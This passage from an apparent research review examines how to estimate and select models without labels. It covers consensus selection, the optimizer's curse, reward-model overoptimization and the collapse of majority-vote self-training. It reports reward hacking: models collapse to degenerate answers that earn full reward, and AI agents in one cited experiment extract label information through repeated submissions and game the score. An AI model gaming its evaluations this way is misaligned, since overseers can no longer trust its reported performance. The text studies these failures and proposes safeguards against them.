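Comparisons across methods are harder, perhaps because a validator favors algorithms whose training objective resembles its own criterion, as Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026) suggest in a companion paper, *Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging*. Several validators are training objectives that researchers reused as scores. Ranking students by confidence when some of them trained with a confidence loss would be a mistake for the same reason.

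Their remedy has three steps:

1. Within each algorithm, every validator nominates one model.
2. The average of all the nominated models' probabilities gives a provisional answer for each image.
3. The team deploys the candidate that agrees most with these answers.

Over seven tasks, this reduced the average regret from 9.3 points for the best single validator to 6.4. When validators could nominate models from any algorithm, the regret was 9.1, which fits the suspicion that validators favour particular algorithms.

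*Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (Kay, Van Horn and colleagues, 2025) introduces CODA, a method that starts from a similar consensus. CODA adds up the probabilities from all the candidate models and provisionally treats the most probable answer as correct. It uses these answers to estimate how often each model mistakes each class for each of the others, and then uses those error rates to estimate the probability that each model is the best. It then selects the examples whose labels would most reduce the uncertainty about which model is best, and a person labels them.

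Before it used any labels, CODA's regret on 26 tasks ranged from 0.1 to 14.8 points, with a median of 1.2. It averaged about 1 point on 12 tasks with 126 classes of object, and 4.5 points on seven language tasks with two or three possible answers. One likely reason for the difference is that wrong answers coincide more often when there are few to choose from, though the tasks differ in other ways too. Most weak-to-strong experiments use yes-or-no questions.

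A few labels usually helped a lot. In over half of the tests, CODA needed fewer than 25 labels to find a model within 1 point of the best. But on a test of grammatical acceptability, the model it chose was 0.4 points below the best after 50 labels and 56 points below after 100. CODA had switched to a model that gave the same answer to every question, because it underestimated how unequal the classes were.

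If all the students were trained by the same supervisor, their consensus would include the mistakes that most of them had learned, and a student that had corrected those mistakes would receive a lower accuracy estimate for disagreeing. Nominating students within each training method would keep one method from dominating the consensus, but the students would still all have learned from the same weak labels.

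The consistency ratio in *Evaluating LLMs Without Oracle Feedback* uses agreement with a single small model. The small model labels each text by comparing it with a user-labelled sample equal in size to 5% of the data. A large language model labels the same text twice, once without the small model's label in the prompt and once with it. The ratio is the number of texts on which all three labels match, divided by the number on which they don't.

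The paper reports correlations of 0.72 to 0.93 between this ratio and accuracy, but each correlation is for one language model across ten datasets. The correlations therefore measure how well the ratio identifies which datasets are easy for a model, not whether it can identify the best model on a given dataset.

The evidence on that second question is weak. Among four language models, the ratio ranked Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash first on all ten datasets. Gemini was the most accurate model on six of them, and the largest regret on the other four was 7.8 points. The average regret was 1.4 points, but always using Gemini, without calculating the ratio, would have given the same result.

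### An experiment that would settle it

Researchers could test the estimators directly with models of the size Goel and colleagues used. They would need several students and several supervisors, ideally including people who are not task experts. They would apply plain training, the confidence loss, early stopping, ensembling and label filtering to each supervisor-student pair. Four supervisors, three students, five methods and five settings per method make 300 configurations per dataset, or at least 900 training runs with three seeds.

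The researchers should fix every estimator in advance, including settings such as the four hyperparameters in the measure by Xue and colleagues. They should calculate the estimates on questions that no student trained on. Ericsson and colleagues found that their best validators led to better model choices when calculated on held-out images.

A separate group would keep the trusted labels and release them once, after all the estimates were final. This would prevent the repeated submissions that let some agents in Wen and colleagues' experiment extract information about the labels. About 4,000 trusted labels per dataset would be enough for most comparisons. With that many labels, if two students disagree on 10% of yes-or-no questions, the measured difference in their accuracy has a standard error of half a percentage point.

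The first result to report is the rank correlation within each supervisor and method family, because pooling supervisors could make a useless estimator look good. For example, if better supervisors produce students that are both more accurate and more confident, confidence will correlate with accuracy across the pool even if it can't rank the students of any one supervisor. The next result to report is the correlation across methods for the same supervisor and student, because that is the situation in which a team chooses a method.

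An estimator is useful only if its choices beat a default configuration, such as the confidence loss with its published settings, so its regret should be compared with the default's. The consistency ratio would fail this test with Gemini as the default. Choosing with a small set of trusted labels would be another good comparison. When Xiong and colleagues chose models by their accuracy on 25 labelled brain scans, or on 5% of the other images, the chosen models averaged 79.5% accuracy. The best validators reached 78.2%, and the best models 84.5%.

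The researchers should also record the share of its supervisor's mistakes that each student repeats. If an estimator's bias rises steadily with that share, they may be able to fit a correction using the students of some supervisors and test whether it improves the ranking of students trained by the other supervisors.

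## What happens when models are selected or trained to score well

An estimator that ranks a few ordinary students correctly may stop working once a team uses it to choose among many students, or trains a student to raise its estimated accuracy. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) state in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

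Goodhart's law covers several different problems. When there are many candidates, chance has probably inflated the highest estimate. Estimates that usually track accuracy can also stop doing so at extreme values, so that a useless student scores highest. Training students to raise the estimate can create such a student even if none existed before.

### The best of 50 students

Suppose a team has 50 students whose true accuracies are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 points. It uses an unbiased estimator whose errors are also normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 points, and are unrelated to the true accuracies. The variances add up, so the estimates have a standard deviation of √(4 + 4), or about 2.8 points. The highest of 50 normally distributed values is on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so the student with the highest estimate appears to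 be about 6.4 points better than the average student.

Gao and colleagues give a formula for how much of such a lead is real:

true lead = apparent lead × variance of true accuracies / (variance of true accuracies + variance of errors)

Here the fraction is 4/8, so the winner is only 3.2 points better than average. If the average student is 80% accurate, the team expects the winner to be 86.4% accurate, but its actual accuracy is 83.2%.

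Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, named this effect. Every estimate can be unbiased on its own, but the option with the highest estimate still tends to disappoint, because a high estimate is more likely to contain a lucky error. The overestimate grows with the number of candidates:

| Number of students | Winner's apparent lead | Winner's true lead | Lead of the truly best student |
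|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.4 points | 1.2 points | 1.7 points |
| 10 | 4.4 points | 2.2 points | 3.1 points |
| 50 | 6.4 points | 3.2 points | 4.5 points |
| 1,000 | 9.2 points | 4.6 points | 6.5 points |

The search is still worthwhile. With 50 students, the selection regret is 1.3 points on average, compared with 4.5 for a random choice.

The overestimate is smaller when the candidates differ widely in true value. In a 2007 correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler give figures for three options. If all three are equally good, the chosen one's estimate is too high by 0.85 standard deviations of the error. If their true values are one standard deviation apart, the overestimate is 0.54 and the best option is chosen 73% of the time. If they are three standard deviations apart, the overestimate is 0.07 and the best option is chosen 98% of the time. The original paper gave 0.22 instead of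 0.54 for the case of one standard deviation.

### Useless students with high scores

Chance errors like these inflate the winner's estimate, but a higher estimate still means a higher expected accuracy. Gao and colleagues point out that if chance errors were the only problem, raising a proxy score would always improve the true result, but in their experiments it eventually got worse.

Label-free estimators can fail this way because each one measures something that good students usually have, and some useless students have even more of it. Suppose half of the right answers to a set of yes-or-no questions are "yes". The supervisor is 75% accurate, also says yes half of the time, and never contradicts itself. Here are three degenerate students:

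| | Always says yes | Copies the supervisor | Answers at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| Agreement between seeds | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Highest possible average confidence | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Contradictions between opposite questions | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Departure from the supervisor | 50% | 0% | 50% |

A team that combines two estimators should check which of these students would score well on both. Seed agreement and confidence are a poor pair, since the student that always says yes and the copy of the supervisor can get perfect scores on both. Seed agreement and departure from the supervisor (the misfit) are a better pair, because the copy scores low on departure and the random student scores low on seed agreement. The student that always says yes still scores well on both.

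Combining opposite questions with misfit, the rate at which a student disagrees with the supervisor, exposes all three students. The constant and random students give contradictory answers to opposite questions, and the copy of the supervisor has no misfit. Paraphrases would work less well than opposite questions, because a student that always says yes gives the same answer to every paraphrase. Agreement with the supervisor adds no information beyond misfit, because on yes-or-no questions it equals 100% minus misfit.

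Even the best of these pairs can miss a student that consistently applies a false rule its supervisor doesn't share, because such a student can pass every check in the table.

A larger search is more likely to include a degenerate student. If one configuration in 1,000 collapses to a single answer, a set of 50 has a 5% chance of including one, and a set of 1,000 has a 63% chance. Both CODA and confidence-based selection in domain adaptation have selected useless models in practice.

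### An early measurement with reward models

Gao and colleagues measured how a proxy fails as optimisation gets stronger. Human preferences are expensive to collect, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its preference labels and optimised a chatbot's replies against these. They either generated n replies and kept the one with the highest score, or trained the chatbot with reinforcement learning to make high-scoring replies more likely.

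With both methods, the score from the large reward model rose at first and then fell, while the score being optimised kept rising. For the best of n replies, the gain followed the formula

true gain = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised chatbot and the original, and α and β depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and is gone at twice that distance. The researchers fitted the formula with n up to 1,000, and it still held when they raised n to 60,000.

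Larger reward models and more training data gave better results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines how far to optimise against a proxy given the number of comparisons used to train it. A team with a label-free estimator has no comparisons, so it can't calculate a stopping point this way.

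### Training a model on its own majority answer

Several research groups have trained language models on a signal much like agreement between seeds. The usual method has four steps:

1. Sample many answers to an unlabelled question from the model.
2. Treat the most common answer as correct.
3. Give each answer a reward of 1 if it matches and 0 if it doesn't.
4. Update the model to make rewarded answers more likely, and repeat with its new answers.

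Accuracy can rise sharply at first. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, trained models on test questions without using the answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on the AIME 2024 competition and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. On GPQA's science questions, it fell slightly, from 29.1% to 27.7%.

The model improved on AIME even though the majority answer was right for only 37% of the questions at the start. Even then, 92% of the rewards were correct, because the model's wrong answers were so scattered that most didn't match the majority answer even when it was wrong, and so rightly received 0. On yes-or-no questions, however, a wrong majority answer makes every reward wrong.

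Longer training can destroy the gains. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of reward on three sets of mathematics problems. At its best, the model was about twice as accurate on held-out competitions as before training. On two of the sets, it roughly matched a model trained with true answers. On DAPO, a harder set of about 17,000 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed while the reward jumped. By step 1,200, the model answered every problem with "1" surrounded by incoherent text.

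A model that answers "1" every time is like the student that always says yes, and it earns the highest possible reward. In an example from *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a model worked out that a sugar solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose but gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a mechanics problem that it had solved correctly in its reasoning, and both answers got full reward.

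### How far these rewards scale

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared five rewards that need no labels, one based on the majority vote and four on measures of confidence. Accuracy rose and then fell with all five, and changing the training settings mostly changed when the fall began. Even the most stable settings led to collapse after about 1,000 steps.

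The failures depended on how each reward was calculated. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer led to very short answers, because each extra word lowers that probability. Rewarding low average entropy led to repetition, because repeated words are easy to predict. Models trained on the majority vote or on a measure called self-certainty declined more slowly.

He and colleagues explain the rise and fall with the mathematics of a single update. If the majority answer to a question has probability p, then fully optimising against its reward gives it the new probability

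p × k / (p × k + 1 − p)

where k is a constant greater than 1 that depends on how strongly training keeps the model close to its previous version. This multiplies the odds of the majority answer by k. With k = 2, an answer that starts at 40% goes to 57%, then 73%, then 84%, whether or not it is right. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) likewise proves that a majority reward pushes the most likely answer towards a probability of 1.

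In one experiment, He et al. trained a model on 32 problems for which its majority answer was nearly always wrong. After 100 steps, the majority answers to all 32 were wrong, and the model's agreement with them was approaching 100%. An estimate based on agreement would have put accuracy close to 100% when it was actually close to zero.

Yet the same model got better at other competition problems. Small training sets seemed to prevent collapse. Over 600 steps, models trained on 32 or 128 problems remained stable, while those trained on 512 or more collapsed. The researchers suggest that a model trained on a small set learns isolated answers to its problems, whereas training on a large set changes the model's behaviour more generally.

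He et al. also propose using the time until collapse to choose a base model. Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse tended to gain more from later training with true answers. This measure needs labels, although they describe it as label-free, because they define collapse as the point where fewer than 1% of rewards match those based on the true answers. A team might be able to use a sudden jump in agreement as the sign of collapse instead.

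### When wrong labels cancel out

Training on wrong majority answers can help because a model learns from many questions at once. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) found that less than 1% of the change in a model's output on a question comes from that question's own reward, and the rest comes from other questions in the same batch. Wrong rewards do little harm if they push the model in unrelated directions, but their effects add up if they push it in the same direction.

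The researchers tested this by corrupting the rewards for a fixed set of answers and comparing the resulting update with the one from correct rewards. A value of 1 means the two updates point in the same direction, and a negative value means they point in broadly opposite directions. Sampling error can push the value slightly above 1.

| Source of the errors | Wrong rewards | Match with the correct update |
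|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Random changes | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| A rule based on the answer's length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| The same rule, applied to more answers | 31.4% | −0.13 |

A supervisor's misconceptions probably resemble the length rule more than the random changes, because they affect many questions in the same way. Wilson and colleagues expect self-generated labels to fail where misconceptions are widely shared, though they did not test weak supervision. Even without shared errors, 20 steps of training with majority rewards raised the majority answer's accuracy on MATH-500 from 74.7% to 77.2%, while the same number of steps with true rewards raised it to 84.5%.

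Weak supervision also leads to a different kind of degenerate student. When the target is the model's own majority answer, the model can earn full reward by giving the same answer to every question. Weak labels are fixed in advance, so a constant answer would often fail to match them, and a student earns full reward by copying its supervisor.

Wen and colleagues report a case in which training a student on a label-free score worked well. One of their AI agents' methods first trained a student on weak labels that a probe of its internal activations had helped to filter. It then made small random changes to the student's weights and moved towards those that raised this score:

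score = (1 − |p − (1 − q)|) × |2p − 1|

The task was to choose the better of two chatbot replies. The student gives probability p to the reply listed first, and probability q to the reply listed first after the two are swapped. A student that always picks the first reply (p = q = 1) scores 0, and so does one that is always undecided (p = q = 0.5). But a student that always prefers the longer reply can score 1.

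The method reached a performance gap recovered of 0.93, but the agents developed it with the help of scores based on hidden trusted labels.

### Reducing the overestimate

Comparing fewer students makes the winner's estimated accuracy more realistic, but it doesn't produce a better student. In the earlier table, going from 50 students to 10 reduces the overestimate from 3.2 points to 2.2, and the winner's true lead falls by the same amount. The stronger reason to limit the search is that a smaller search is less likely to include degenerate students.

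Another remedy is to choose the student with one estimator and judge it with another. If the two estimators' errors are unrelated, the second correctly estimates the lead of the winner of the 50 at 3.2 points on average. If their errors are equally large and have a correlation of 0.5, the second still overestimates the lead by 1.6 points on average. The correlation could be high, because imitating the supervisor raises several label-free estimates at once. Seed agreement and confidence would again be a poor pair.

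Evaluation with a closely related model can be badly wrong. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani and colleagues, 2026) studied methods for matching refugees to places. Evaluations that relied on a model's predictions showed gains of around 60% even when the true effect was zero. Published gains in this field range from 22% to 75%.

The second estimator must also be kept out of the search, because a team that rejects each winner and tries again until the second estimate looks good is selecting on both. Wen and colleagues found that limiting how often their agents could check their scores prevented gaming only when the limit was very strict, such as ten submissions over hundreds of hours. With looser limits, the agents used their submissions more carefully but still gamed the score. The researchers recommend testing the resulting methods on entirely new datasets.

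Using new questions with the same estimator is less effective. *Valuing Winners* (2026) compares statistical corrections for selected winners and finds that cross-fitting, which selects on one part of the data and evaluates on another, does best when the options are similar. Cross-fitting removes only the errors that come from limited data. With 10,000 unlabelled questions, an agreement rate of 80% has a standard error of 0.4 points, so most of a 2-point error would be the estimator's bias for that student and would reappear on new questions.

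A team can also shrink the winner's estimate towards the average, using the formula for the true lead. In the example, this correctly reduces the lead from 6.4 points to 3.2. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) applies shrinkage to A/B tests, which compare versions of a product on randomly chosen groups of users. Random assignment lets analysts work out how large the chance errors are.

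With label-free estimates, the team knows only the total variance of the estimates, which is 8 in the example. If differences in true accuracy account for 7 of the 8, the winner's true lead is 5.6 points, but if they account for only 1, it is 0.8. The team would have to guess the split or measure it on similar tasks with trusted labels. Shrinking every estimate by the same fraction also leaves the ranking unchanged, so a degenerate winner would still come first.

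### Preventing collapse during training

Shafayat and colleagues tried several ways to avoid collapse. One was to take the majority answers from the original model and keep them fixed, which made training more stable with similar accuracy. Wilson and colleagues are less optimistic about fixed labels, which in their tests were nearly as accurate as fresh ones but produced a much weaker update in the right direction.

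Training on only the easiest third of the DAPO problems also prevented collapse during three passes through the data. Shafayat and colleagues could select these problems without labels by measuring how often the model's answers agreed with each other. This selection could be risky for a student of a weak supervisor, because the questions with the most agreement may include those where the student has learned a misconception.

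A 2026 survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, concludes that safeguards make majority rewards less likely to reinforce mistakes, but that the reward still depends on the model's own answers. External checks avoid this problem where they are available. For example, *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses tools to check answers before they count towards the consensus, which can stop a popular wrong answer from gaining more votes.

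### A final check with trusted labels

A team can detect a degenerate student with even a few trusted labels. Suppose it requires its chosen student to answer at least 16 of 20 labelled questions correctly. A student that is 90% accurate passes 96% of the time, while one that is 50% accurate passes only 0.6% of the time. The check is reliable only if the labels played no part in choosing the student and the team doesn't keep testing new students on them until one passes.

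Labels can also help a team decide when to stop training. Shafayat and colleagues found that labels for 1% of the DAPO problems, about 170, were enough to stop near peak accuracy. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on all their test sets, so labels from a related task might be enough.

Detecting the optimizer's curse takes more labels than detecting a collapse. In the example of the 50 students, the winning student had an estimated accuracy of 86.4% and a true accuracy of 83.2%. The team would need about 500 trusted labels to measure that student's accuracy with a margin of error of 3.2 percentage points, the size of the gap.
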